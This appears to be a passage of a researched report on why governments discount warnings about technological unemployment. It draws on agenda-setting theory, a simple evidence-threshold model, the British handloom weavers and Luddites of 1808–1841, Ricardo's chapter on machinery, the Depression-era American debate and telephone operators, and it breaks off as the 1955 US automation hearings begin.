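# Why governments discount job losses from technology, and what changes their minds

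## How a problem reaches government, and what it means to discount one

Since the early nineteenth century, people have warned governments that machines would put large numbers out of work, and governments have often replied that the danger was distant, small or likely to correct itself. For example, in a paper first circulated in 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In March 2017 the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, told the news site Axios that job losses to artificial intelligence were 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our radar screen".

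It is not obvious who was right. Schneider and Vipond (2023) point out in *The Past and Future of Work*, a review of the economic history, that later studies produced lower figures than Frey and Osborne's, though still worrying ones. US unemployment was about 4.4% when Mnuchin spoke and about 3.5% at the end of 2019, so the Treasury suffered no visible consequences for its calm. But Mnuchin gave no argument that anyone could check for his estimate of 50 to 100 years, and particular towns and trades can suffer a good deal of harm even when national unemployment is low.

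### Why economists expect lost jobs to be replaced

Displacement is the loss of a job, or of the chance to be hired, because a machine, program or import now does the work. Technological unemployment, a term John Maynard Keynes popularised in a 1930 essay, arises when labour-saving technology eliminates jobs faster than the economy creates others. A weaver who loses work to a power loom is displaced even if a railway is hiring in the next county, but there is technological unemployment only if the economy as a whole creates too few other jobs.

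Most economists have expected that it will, and an example with one product shows their reasoning. Suppose a machine halves the labour needed to make a shirt, labour is the only cost, and competition forces makers to pass the saving on, so the price halves too. If customers then buy twice as many shirts, the industry employs as many people as before. If they buy more than that, it hires. If they buy fewer, it sheds workers, but customers also spend less on shirts in total and have money left for other things that somebody has to make. If the manufacturer keeps the saving as profit, the owners spend or invest it. Some people find work building and repairing the machines, and over time new technology creates occupations that nobody had thought of.

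The historical record supports the economists on the total number of jobs. Schneider and Vipond write that more jobs have appeared than vanished over the last two hundred years. They add that some workers were unemployed for a time or saw their skills lose value, and that the shocks may have left places, and the children of those affected, at a lasting disadvantage.

The argument can fail at several points. The money saved may go unspent, as happens in a slump. The new jobs may be two hundred miles away, or need skills that a displaced worker of 55 will not learn. They may arrive a generation late. Machines may also do the new work, which is the main argument of those who think AI differs from earlier technology. Economists do not dismiss this last possibility as they once did. Schneider and Vipond cite a poll in which 35–40% of leading economists agreed that AI would increase long-term unemployment.

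Assessments of the risk also depend on which period of the past officials consult. Data from the last fifty years are plentiful, but Schneider and Vipond suspect that the first Industrial Revolution, roughly 1750 to 1850, displaced labour on a scale unmatched since. They say that an economist in 1750 with excellent recent data and modern methods would still have failed to predict the century that followed. They present this as a possibility, and an official may fairly ask why governments should plan for a repeat of the more alarming period.

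When unemployment rises, economists have disagreed about what kind it is. On the aggregate-demand view, it comes mainly from too little total spending, and tax cuts, public spending or lower interest rates will cure it. On the structural view, it comes from a mismatch between workers' skills or location and the available jobs, so more spending alone will not cure it and governments need to retrain people or help them move. Walter Heller, President Kennedy's chief economic adviser, and the labour economist Charles Killingsworth took opposite sides in the early 1960s. In principle, vacancies should be scarce nearly everywhere if spending is too low, whereas a mismatch should leave many jobs unfilled in some places while people elsewhere cannot find work. In practice, both conditions occur together, and a strong boom tends to draw in workers whom employers had considered unsuitable.

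The dispute matters here because an official who holds the aggregate-demand view would prescribe the same remedy for job losses whatever their cause, and so has little need for an opinion about machines. This view is respectable and has often been correct about total employment, but it also lets a finance ministry set aside a warning about automation without examining it.

### How problems get attention

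A minister may believe a warning and still do nothing, because other problems are more pressing. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, observe that American policymakers usually have plenty of information. Interest groups, agencies, think tanks and academics send them more of it on scores of subjects at once, and the hard part is deciding what to drop. Political scientists use the term "agenda" for the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time, and they have several accounts of how a problem gets onto it.

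*Up and Down with Ecology* (Anthony Downs, 1972) described a five-stage cycle of public attention to a problem. In the first stage, only experts and interest groups are alarmed, although conditions are usually worse then than when the public later notices. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, which is also very confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third, people slowly learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem stems partly from arrangements that benefit many of them. In the fourth, they become discouraged, threatened or bored, and another issue arrives. In the fifth, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest. The agencies and programmes that governments created during the excitement almost always survive, so the problem does not quite return to where it began. For example, the Office of Economic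 Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency created in the 1960s, was still running after poverty had faded as a central issue, though on far less money than the problem required.

Downs thought problems go through this cycle when most people do not suffer from them, the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and the subject is not exciting in itself. He named unemployment among the problems that hurt only a minority, usually under 15% of the population. Displacement by machines fits the other two conditions about as well, since most people gain from cheaper goods and slow job losses are not exciting to watch on television. However, the theory is hard to disprove because its stages have no fixed length.

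John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* gives less weight to the public's mood and more to timing. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise the framework as three streams of activity. The problem stream holds the conditions competing for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposed solutions. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and what politicians take the national mood to be. When advocates join the three, a window opens in which a proposal can be adopted. A proposed retraining scheme might therefore go unused for years, despite high unemployment, until an election brings in a government that wants one.

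In Kingdon's account, policymakers notice problems through indicators (statistics that track a condition), feedback on existing programmes, or a crisis, a striking symbol or their own experience. He thought indicators and feedback were often too weak without a push from one of the others. The framework is less useful for explaining subjects on which nothing changes for decades. For these, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses the idea of a policy monopoly, a stable arrangement that controls both how people define an issue and who has institutional access to it. A finance ministry could hold such a monopoly over unemployment if its economists decide what counts as the cause and labour ministries or unions have to argue in its terms.

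Kingdon called the crisis that provides the push a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, who studies disasters, found the idea too broad to test, and made the point again in a 2018 workshop paper. In 1997 he defined a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of it, strikes an identifiable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. He included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which events will matter. Birkland found that some events leave lasting changes, whereas Downs expected attention to fade with the problem largely unsolved. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. DeLeo and colleagues note that American school shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy, because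 each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem.

In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner looked at the pattern across many subjects at once, using yearly percentage changes in US budget categories from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. If policymakers responded in proportion to events, weighing many indicators and adjusting a little each year, the changes should form a bell curve, because the sum of many separate influences tends towards one. The real distribution has a tall, narrow peak and fat tails. Most programmes barely departed from their usual growth (the typical one grew by about 4% a year), a few rose or fell sharply, and there were fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would produce. Other researchers have found similar shapes in British and German national budgets, in Danish local ones and in Texas school districts.

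Jones and Baumgartner argue that policymakers ignore most signals until something breaks through. Errors build up in the meantime, and policy then has to catch up in a jump. Officials had plenty of information about abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until newspapers and broadcasters published the photographs. Governments can also overreact to vague signals, and Jones and Baumgartner give the invasion of Iraq over "weapons of mass destruction" as an example. One objection is that budgets jump because of sudden events such as wars and financial crises. They answer that even very uneven indicators should add up to a bell curve, provided there are enough of them and no few dominate. That condition may not hold in wartime. Fat tails in the distribution of budget changes show that governments move in jumps, but not that any particular quiet period was a mistake.

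### Why job loss makes a poor focusing event

Displacement fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. A firm may take years to adopt a new machine or program, and may cut its workforce by not replacing people who leave. A young person whom nobody hires has no dismissal letter to show a reporter. The losses are spread across many employers, who know about them long before statisticians do. A plant closure comes closest to a focusing event, since it has a date and a place and everybody hears of it at the same time. But people then argue about what caused it, because the plant may have bought robots, lost customers to imports and gone through a recession, all within three years.

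A problem that develops slowly can still get a government response. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, concluded that Covid-19 failed most of Birkland's tests for a focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic, it struck everywhere, and American officials knew of it before the public did. It still took over the agenda, and Congress passed eleven related laws between March and August 2020. They also concluded that indicators that accumulate quickly enough can have the same effect as a focusing event.

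Even a slow accumulation of cases is sometimes enough to get policymakers' attention. In an analysis of quarterly figures from 1995 to 2020, a rise of about eight human cases of avian influenza was associated with roughly a third more entries on emerging diseases in the Congressional Record. For SARS, a rise of about 685 cases was associated with only 16% more. Avian influenza never became a pandemic, yet policymakers used the time to revisit emergency organisation and the liability laws for vaccines. This counts against the view that governments cannot prepare for gradual harms. However, a laboratory test can confirm a case of avian influenza, so people can agree on the number of confirmed cases whatever their politics. No test can confirm that a worker lost a job to a machine, so an official who does not want to act on displacement can always ask for better proof.

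### How much proof to ask for

The strength of proof that officials require before they act is their evidence threshold. They seldom state it, but a simple rule gives an idea of where it ought to lie. Let *p* be the chance of severe disruption, *L* the loss that early action would avoid if the disruption came, and *C* the cost of the programme. Acting early pays if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

If a programme costs $10 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss, it is worth funding when the chance of that loss is above 10%, so mass displacement doesn't have to be likely to justify the programme.

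An official's own incentives can differ from the public's. Suppose that voters and auditors blame officials fully for wasted money but only one-fifth as much for harm they fail to prevent. The $100 billion now weighs like $20 billion, and the threshold rises to 50%. If the blame for unprevented harm falls to one-tenth, the threshold reaches 100%, and no forecast short of certainty is enough. These numbers are illustrative and somewhat harsh, because they count the programme as waste even when the disruption arrives. If critics complain of waste only when the disruption does not arrive, the official compares (1 − *p*) × $10 billion with *p* × $20 billion, and the threshold is one-third, still more than three times what the public's interest requires.

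Officials also have a good reason to wait, because they may learn whether a programme is needed. Suppose there is a 20% chance of disruption, and a $10 billion programme would bring $100 billion in benefits if it happened. Acting now has an expected benefit of $20 billion, for a net gain of $10 billion. But suppose a year's study would settle whether disruption is coming, and the programme would work just as well a year later. The government would then spend the money only if it was needed, and the expected gain would be 0.2 × ($100 billion − $10 billion), or $18 billion, which is $8 billion more than from acting now.

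But waiting is better only if the delay does little damage. Training centres need teachers and courses, and a new benefit needs a law and an office to pay it, all of which can take years. If the programme starts late and avoids only half of the loss, waiting is worth 0.2 × ($50 billion − $10 billion), or $8 billion, and acting at once is better. In this example, acting at once is better whenever a late start would avoid less than 60% of the loss. A year's study also rarely settles the question, which further weakens the case for waiting. An official who says "wait and see" is therefore claiming both that the evidence will improve and that there will still be time to act, and can be asked to justify both claims.

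In real governments, the threshold also changes. Jones and Baumgartner argue that it depends on how crowded the agenda is and how many people have mobilised behind an issue. A cabinet might act on figures about job losses in a quiet year but leave the same figures unread during a war.

### Discounting and sound judgement

In this report, discounting a warning means giving it less weight in policy than the evidence available at the time would justify. Several explanations for this recur, and each should leave different evidence in a case.

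| Possible explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Economic doctrine | Officials cite the long record of job creation in reply to a warning about one trade or region |
| Responsibility for growth | The ministry that assesses the warning also promotes the technology, and money goes to enablement (public support for faster adoption) before it goes to displaced workers |
| Budget cost | Officials accept the warning in private and object to the price |
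| Weak statistics | Officials ask for figures that no agency collects |
| Disputed attribution | Officials concede the job losses and argue about the cause |
| Losers with little political power | Organised trades or marginal constituencies get help, while others with similar losses do not |

These reasons overlap, and officials may give one reason but act on another. A treasury that does not want to spend can cite weak statistics, for example. Its motives are easier to judge once the stated obstacle is gone. If the figures arrive and the answer is still no, the figures were probably not the reason. Political power is harder to observe because it depends partly on whom workers blame for their losses, a question survey researchers took up in the 2010s.

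Whether a warning came true is a poor guide to whether officials discounted it. If a programme is worth starting only when the chance of disruption reaches 10%, officials with good grounds for putting the chance at 5% are right to decline it, even though disruption will follow one time in twenty. Officials who brush aside a 30% chance are wrong to do so, even though no disruption will follow seven times in ten. So neither the low unemployment of 2019 nor a crash that year could have settled whether Mnuchin discounted the problem. The judgement should rest on what officials knew and how they handled it, including whether they looked for the data they said was missing, whether they said what would change their minds and then changed them when it happened, and whether they demanded more proof than they did for other dangers of similar size, such as floods or epidemics.

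Officials can also discount a warning by responding to a different claim. Suppose a programme for one coalfield would cost $200 million and avoid a loss of $1 billion if the pits closed. It is worth funding if the chance of closure is above a threshold of 20%. If that chance is 60%, an official who rejects the programme because mass unemployment across the country is very unlikely has discounted the warning about the coalfield, even if they are right about the country.

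## Inquiries before 1945: British handloom weavers and the American Depression

British handloom weavers petitioned Parliament about the collapse of their pay for some thirty years from 1808. Select committees and a royal commission studied the trade at length, and by the 1830s hardly any MP denied that the weavers were close to starvation. Parliament still refused the legal minimum rate of pay that the weavers most wanted and offered nothing in its place, and a lack of evidence cannot have been the reason. American officials spent much of the 1930s, during the worst unemployment in the country's history, studying how machines affected employment, and they too produced no policy on the subject.

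### How weaving filled up with people

The weavers' trouble began with a boom in their trade. Factories started spinning cotton by machine in the 1770s, which made yarn very cheap and created a need for more weavers. Weaving was still a hand trade that people could learn quickly and practise at home, so thousands took it up, including former spinners. By the early nineteenth century, one British man in ten was weaving cotton, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016), and in the best years a weaver earned two or three times as much as a labourer. Many economists of the time concluded that machinery soon creates work for the people it displaces.

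When machines reached weaving itself, no other trade was waiting to absorb the workers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, bring together these figures for the cotton industry (a shilling, written s, was worth 12 pence, written d):

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Handloom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | – | almost none | 20s |
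| 1813–15 | 200,000 | 2,400 | – |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 8s 3d |
| 1830 | – | – | 6s 3d |
| 1833–34 | 250,000 | 100,000 | – |

Handloom weavers' pay fell by more than two-thirds in 24 years while their number kept rising. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in the years 1818–25, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The number of weavers fell only later, to roughly 40,000 by 1850.

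Power looms cannot have caused most of the early fall in weavers' pay. In 1820 there were still about 17 handloom weavers for every power loom, and the machine was not much faster than a good weaver. War had closed export markets, and people kept joining the trade even as rates dropped. The timing of the fall is also in some doubt. Allen, using cloth and yarn prices, finds that good weavers out-earned labourers until about 1815. But power looms improved quickly, and by the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. MPs could reasonably blame bad trade for the weavers' distress in 1811, but that explanation was weak by 1835.

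Some historians have attributed the weavers' persistence in their trade to stubbornness, since working at home let them choose their own hours, unlike factory work. Acemoglu and Johnson think this is only part of the explanation. Before the 1820s, cotton factories hired too few people to take in many weavers, and no other industry nearby was booming.

### Petitions and frame-breaking

In 1808 the weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage. Many employers would have accepted one, according to an older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, because small masters were undercutting everybody else. A Commons committee unanimously refused. In 1811 weavers from Lancashire and Scotland tried again and asked for public money as well. Another committee's reply to their petitions appears in *On Petition of Several Weavers* in Hansard, the published record of Parliament.

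The committee members lamented the weavers' distress, but they blamed it on poor sales of cotton goods and thought it was temporary. They wrote that any objection to labour-saving machines would have applied equally to the loom when it was new. They held that interfering with wages would violate each person's liberty to sell his own labour, and that Parliament would have to do for every trade what it did for one. They objected most firmly to grants of money, which they said would excite expectations "unbounded in extent" and draw labour into the wrong trades. Most of these objections did not depend on how badly the weavers were doing, so better evidence of distress could not have answered them.

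That same year, stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire began breaking machines at night in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. Most of the frames they broke were of an old design. The knitters objected that employers used them to make shoddy goods with untrained labour at reduced rates. In 1812 the attacks spread to Yorkshire, where cloth finishers broke the shearing frames that were replacing them, and to Lancashire, where crowds attacked mills that had power looms. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed districts. In March 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime to break a stocking or lace frame. Lord Byron had opposed the measure in his first speech in the House of Lords, arguing that poverty had driven the men to break the frames. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men for crimes connected with the attacks, including the murder of a mill owner.

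The Luddite attacks come close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden, violent and local, everybody heard of them at once, and Parliament legislated within months. But ministers treated them as a public order problem and did not act on the knitters' and weavers' complaints about pay. In 1813 Parliament repealed the clauses of an Elizabethan statute that had let magistrates set wages. The weavers' demand was conservative because, as *The Industrial Revolution* points out, they had been asking magistrates to enforce that law.

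The weavers did get some help from the Old Poor Law, though it was not designed for them. Under this law, which dated from about 1600, parishes supported people in hard times, and in Lancashire they topped up weavers' wages. Vickers and Ziebarth (2019), in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change*, call this a passive response, meaning that an existing policy expands automatically when technology displaces people. In 1834 Parliament replaced it with a much harsher system, intended to push able-bodied applicants into workhouses. One weaver who gave evidence to Parliament after forty years in the trade expected to end up under the new system.

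### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the most influential economist in Britain, entered Parliament in 1819 and told the Commons that year that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he withdrew the claim in "On Machinery", a new chapter in the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. Acemoglu and Johnson think that events persuaded him, though nobody has found a record of the moment he changed his mind. He had already read and rejected a similar argument from another economist, John Barton, in 1817. In 1819 he sat on a committee on the poor laws, which heard how many workers could not live on their wages. That year troops also broke up a meeting in Manchester of perhaps 60,000 people who wanted political reform, which the weavers' anger had helped to fill.

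His argument used the example of a capitalist who has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessaries that he pays out as wages. In a normal year his workers produce necessaries worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages. One year he sets half of the workers to build a machine. They finish the year with a machine worth £7,500, and the other half produce necessaries worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000, which leaves only £5,500 for wages.

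The capitalist's £7,000 in buildings and tools, £7,500 machine and £5,500 in necessaries still add up to £20,000, so he has lost nothing. If the machine lets the smaller workforce produce £7,500 a year, he can replace the £5,500 and take the same £2,000 profit as before. Yet the money available for wages has fallen by 58%, and total output has halved. The example contradicts Ricardo's earlier assumption that whatever was profitable for the owner would also benefit the workers.

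The result depends on the owner paying for the machine out of money that would have gone on wages. Ricardo thought that owners usually bought machines gradually and out of new savings, which does much less harm, and that cheaper goods would help them to save more and hire more later. So he had shown that machinery could harm workers, but not that it usually did. He wrote that their hostility to it was "not founded on prejudice and error", but he still opposed any law against machines because it would drive capital abroad and reduce the demand for labour at home. When weavers from Stockport petitioned the Commons in 1823, he conceded that machinery must do them some harm, but said that he would not tolerate a law to prevent its use. Although the leading economist of the day agreed with the weavers that machinery harmed them, policy did not change.

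### The wage bill of 1835

By the late 1820s MPs had also accepted that machines were displacing weavers. In an 1827 report, excerpted in *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers*, the Select Committee on Emigration described a "gradual but certain" change from hand looms to power looms. It favoured helping people to emigrate, but Parliament never paid for this on the scale the committee wanted.

John Maxwell, MP for Lanarkshire, obtained a select committee on the weavers in 1834 and again in 1835. Some MPs thought the worst was over. One had told the House that weavers' pay was up by 10–12%. According to Hansard, Maxwell replied that an informant had grossly misled that MP. Even a 12% rise would have added only about 8d to a weekly wage of 5s 6d.

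The 1835 committee listed five causes of distress: machinery, war taxes, changes in the currency that made those taxes heavier, exports of British yarn to foreign weavers, and cut-throat competition between manufacturers with low profits. It recommended a bill drafted by John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and MP for Oldham. The bill's supporters said that respectable manufacturers would set the wage rates and those who undercut them would have to pay the same. The committee's authority was weak, however, because only 25 of its 67 members attended the vote on the report, and ten of them voted against it.

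The Commons debated the bill on 28 July 1835. Charles Poulett Thomson, president of the Board of Trade, asked the House not to let Maxwell introduce it. According to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, he accepted that the weavers were suffering but argued that a minimum wage would not remedy any of the five causes. He said it would have to spread to every trade, and that the kindest course was to end the weavers' "delusion" quickly. He also asked who had read the committee's three volumes of evidence.

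John Bowring, a free-trade radical who had sat on the committee, made the fullest case against the bill. He read out the 1808 committee's verdict that a minimum wage was "wholly inadmissible in principle". He said that a starving weaver would accept 9s for work with a legal rate of 10s, and that employers could evade any list of rates by varying the length, breadth or quality of the cloth. In Spitalfields in London, where the law had fixed silk weavers' pay until the 1820s, some work cost about 5s, compared with 3s to 3s 6d in Manchester, and much of the trade had moved away. He also warned that the bill would give manufacturers a new reason to buy power looms.

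Allen's reconstruction of weaving costs supports Bowring on this last point. He measures a loom's speed in shuttle crossings per minute, allowing for stoppages. A good handloom weaver managed 65. When weavers' pay was high, in 1800–14, power looms could earn their owner a 15% return at a speed of only 38, provided the mill also had a machine for preparing the thread. Had weavers earned no more than building labourers, the looms would have needed a speed of about 64, which engineers did not reach until about 1822. In Ulster, where labour was cheap, manufacturers left linen to hand weavers until wages rose after the famine of the 1840s. A minimum wage high enough to help weavers in 1835 would probably have put many of them out of work sooner.

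The bill's supporters were more persuasive about the unfairness of doing nothing. Hansard's *Hand Loom Weavers*, the fuller record, reports that George Robinson agreed that fixing wages was absurd, but asked whether the House had not already fixed a minimum price for corn. The Corn Laws taxed imported grain, which protected landowners' incomes and made bread more expensive. William Gillon, MP for Falkirk, pointed out that Parliament had voted £1 million for the Protestant clergy in Ireland and £20 million to compensate slave owners in the West Indies. He offered to second a grant of £20 million to the weavers. The House voted 129 to 41 against allowing the bill to be introduced.

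Much less than £20 million would have helped. Two shillings a week for 100,000 weavers comes to £520,000 a year, about 1% of what the central government then spent. A general subsidy might have kept people in a dying trade, but limiting payments to old weavers and those who gave up the loom for good would largely have avoided that. Bowring did suggest modest measures, such as teaching weavers design, publishing typical rates of pay and setting up tribunals for disputes. But he mainly advised weavers to leave the trade, preferably for the power-loom factories, since they were already half-trained for the work.

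Weavers who tried to follow this advice had trouble. Hansard records the MP Charles Hindley saying in December 1837 that weavers applied to the factories in vain. Meanwhile, two government agents were bringing in farm labourers from elsewhere and arranging contracts for them with the mills. The government was therefore helping the weavers' competitors move into factory work.

### The royal commission of 1837–41

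In July 1837 Maxwell asked for a royal commission. Poulett Thomson opposed this too. According to Hansard, he said that the select committee had investigated the subject "most fully" and that there was nothing more to learn, although two years earlier he had mocked its evidence as unread. He also feared an inquiry would raise false hopes. The Commons asked for the commission anyway, and in December he told MPs he hoped its report would "at least set the question at rest".

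In the same debate, Fielden presented a survey of 876 weaving families in Manchester. After rent, fuel, soap and candles, each person had 10½d a week for food and clothing. Mark Philips, an MP for the city, answered with the parish overseers' figures for one district, where the number of families without work had fallen from 275 in August to 76 in December. The two sets of figures are compatible, because Fielden was describing people who had work but could not live on their earnings, and the overseers counted only families without work.

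British History Online lists four commissioners, the first being Nassau Senior, an economist who had helped write the report behind the harsh new poor law. Nine assistant commissioners toured the weaving districts, and two of them also went to the Continent. The commissioners signed their report, largely Senior's work, in February 1841. They attributed low pay to a surplus of weavers and rejected any regulation of wages. They favoured cheaper imported food and better education, and advised weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

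This advice was sensible for a boy of 14 but little use to a man of 60, as one of the commissioners, William Hickson, recognised. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes him as writing that young men were either earning better wages or leaving, and that the old deserved the most pity, having "lived on in hope of better times". A pension for the old would have met the problem he described without drawing anyone into weaving, but Parliament did not create one.

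### Doctrine and votes

*The Industrial Revolution* attributes the inaction to the influence of laissez-faire, the doctrine that the state should leave trade and wages alone. Acemoglu and Johnson stress workers' lack of power. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively until the 1820s. The Reform Act of 1832 still left about four men in five without the vote, including most weavers. Gillon thought the Irish clergy had got their money because they, unlike the weavers, were connected with the aristocracy.

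The votes of individual MPs suggest that they rejected the wage bill because of economic doctrine. Its opponents included radicals such as Joseph Hume, who wanted many more people to have the vote. Bowring spoke against wage boards even though his constituents in Kilmarnock had petitioned for them, but he abstained from the vote out of respect for their wishes. These men believed, probably correctly, that the bill would hurt the weavers.

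Laissez-faire doctrine is a worse explanation for why the government did nothing else, because Parliament did not apply it to everybody. Parliament kept the Corn Laws until 1846 and compensated slave owners. Groups with political influence could get exceptions, but the weavers could not make any minister look for a workable remedy. Refusing to fix wages was sound judgement given what officials knew. But Poulett Thomson went further and discounted the weavers' losses when he said, without examining the cheaper and less harmful options, that no law could relieve them.

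### The American debate, 1928–1941

In the United States the argument began during a boom. Between 1919 and 1929 American factories raised their output by at least half with about the same number of workers, and people began to ask where workers who lost factory jobs were going. Isador Lubin, an economist at the Brookings Institution, traced about 750 displaced workers for a study published in 1929 and found that nearly half were still out of work.

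The same year, a committee chaired by Herbert Hoover published *Recent Economic Changes*, a large survey of the American economy in the 1920s. Its members recognised technological unemployment as a new problem that needed continuing attention, but they were very confident about the total number of jobs. They thought people's wants had no limit and that satisfying one would always make way for another, and they saw "a boundless field before us". The stock market crashed a few months later, and by 1933 about a quarter of the labour force was out of work.

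Many people blamed machines for the unemployment of the Depression. Albert Einstein did so in 1931, according to Pessimists Archive, a project on the history of fears about technology. Henry Ford replied that machines created a hundred jobs for every one they took, and cited his own company as an example. In 1935 the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the agency that gave public jobs to the unemployed, set up a National Research Project to study re-employment and new industrial techniques. Over the next few years its researchers, led by David Weintraub, published dozens of studies on subjects from farm machinery to hand cigar makers who had lost their jobs.

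In 1937 Weintraub estimated that national output would have to be about 20% higher than in 1929 to bring unemployment back to its 1929 level. In a simplified calculation, if each worker produces 10% more than before and the labour force has grown by 9%, output must grow by a factor of 1.10 × 1.09, or about 20%, to employ the same share of the labour force. Someone who held the aggregate-demand view could conclude that the country needed 20% more spending, while someone worried about machines could reply that the target would keep rising as productivity rose.

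President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress in January 1940 that the country had not yet found a way to employ the surplus labour that efficient industry had created. Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of MIT, publicly disagreed. He had argued in a 1938 article that technological unemployment was a myth for industry as a whole, because new industries made up the losses, but accepted that it could be a serious problem in a town whose mill had closed or a craft that a new method had replaced. Both could have been right, since Compton was describing the long-run total and Roosevelt was describing people who were out of work in 1940.

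That spring the Temporary National Economic Committee, a joint body of Congress and federal agencies investigating the concentration of economic power, held hearings on technology. The steelworkers' leader Philip Murray told the committee that automatic strip mills, which rolled sheet steel continuously, would eliminate about 85,000 jobs. The chairman, Senator Joseph O'Mahoney, proposed taxing employers who used more machinery than average, to replace the revenue lost when workers were displaced, but Congress did not adopt the tax.

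### Relief without a policy on machines

The American government did far more for the unemployed than the British government had done for the weavers. The WPA employed more than 3 million people at its peak, and the Social Security Act of 1935 led every state to set up unemployment insurance. Neither programme required anybody to decide what had caused a job loss, so the government could help the unemployed while the causes were still in dispute. A steelworker displaced by a strip mill could qualify, as could a clerk whose firm had gone bankrupt. With so many people out of work, sorting them by cause would have delayed relief for little benefit.

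A policy on technology would have needed an answer to that dispute, and taxing or restricting machines during a slump could have discouraged the investment that a recovery depended on. The nearest thing to such a policy was a limit on how many hours a week cotton mills could run their machines, set by the industry's code under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. The limit was mainly meant to stop overproduction, and the Supreme Court struck down the act in 1935.

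Unemployment then fell sharply during the war, from about 15% in 1940 to little more than 1% in 1944 on the standard estimates, which count people in public relief jobs as unemployed. Employers hired and trained people they had previously turned away. This was strong evidence for the aggregate-demand view, and a presidential commission on automation reasoned in much the same way in 1966. The evidence was imperfect, however, because the armed forces had also taken some 11 million people out of the civilian labour market. With labour so scarce, officials had little reason to go on studying displacement, and in December 1942 Roosevelt ordered the closure of the WPA.

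### What happened to the telephone operators

High employment in 1944 did not show what had happened to the individual workers whom machines displaced before the war. Schneider and Vipond argue that a technology's full effects on workers appear only over the long run. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, follows one large group of displaced workers, telephone operators, through the census.

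Connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the national telephone network, which let callers dial for themselves. Cities converted in different years, and each exchange changed abruptly, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare how young women's employment changed in cities that had converted and in cities that had not yet done so. Because most women changed their surnames on marriage, they also used family trees compiled by genealogists to trace individual operators from one census to the next.

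Dial exchanges eliminated most telephone operators' jobs in the cities that adopted them. Yet young women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as before, even though many conversions took place during the Depression, because secretarial, restaurant and other work grew enough to make up the loss. But women who were already operators were more likely than similar operators elsewhere to have stopped working ten years later, and those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

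Compton's optimism about total employment was right for this occupation, and so was the concern about workers whose craft had been replaced. The result may not apply to a technology that affects many occupations at once, since the operators were a small share of working women and clerical work was expanding. It shows that the harm can be concentrated in a group small enough to help at modest cost. AT&T also planned its conversions well in advance, so it would have been possible to find out which operators would lose their jobs and roughly when.

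## Hearings without legislation under Eisenhower, 1953–1960

When the Second World War ended, many Americans expected the Depression to return. The Employment Act of 1946 committed the federal government to promoting high employment and created a joint congressional committee to study the economy. The Depression did not return, and unemployment was about 3% in 1953, when Dwight Eisenhower became president. A recession followed, but employers were hiring strongly again by 1955. Officials heard that year's warnings about machines during a boom, as Hoover's committee had in 1929.

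An executive at the Ford Motor Company had coined the word "automation" for equipment that moved parts from one machine to the next without anyone handling them, and people soon applied it to computers and almost any other automatic device. In 1955 Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of unions, told the joint committee about an engine-block line on which 41 workers did a job that had once needed 117. He warned of mass unemployment if the government did not plan ahead. The next day, according to Time's *Automation*, Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called such fears "just plain silly". He pointed out that the number of telephone operators had risen by 79% between 1940 and 1950 despite dial phones, and that in 15 years jobs had grown by 35% and the population by only 22%.

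Fairless's figures were weak evidence. He counted from about 1940, when unemployment was still very high, so much of the growth in jobs was recovery from the Depression. The number of operators did rise, but that did not help the women who had lost their jobs when their exchanges converted to dialling before the war. Reuther's example was also weak evidence, because the number of workers on one line depends on engine sales as well as on the machine.

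### Nine days of testimony

The Joint Committee on the Economic Report appointed a subcommittee to study automation in March 1955. In April the CIO held a national conference, largely to press for a congressional investigation. The conference papers appeared as *The Challenge of Automation*. Newspapers and popular magazines were also running so many articles on whether automation was a blessing or a curse that the committee took them as a sign of public concern.

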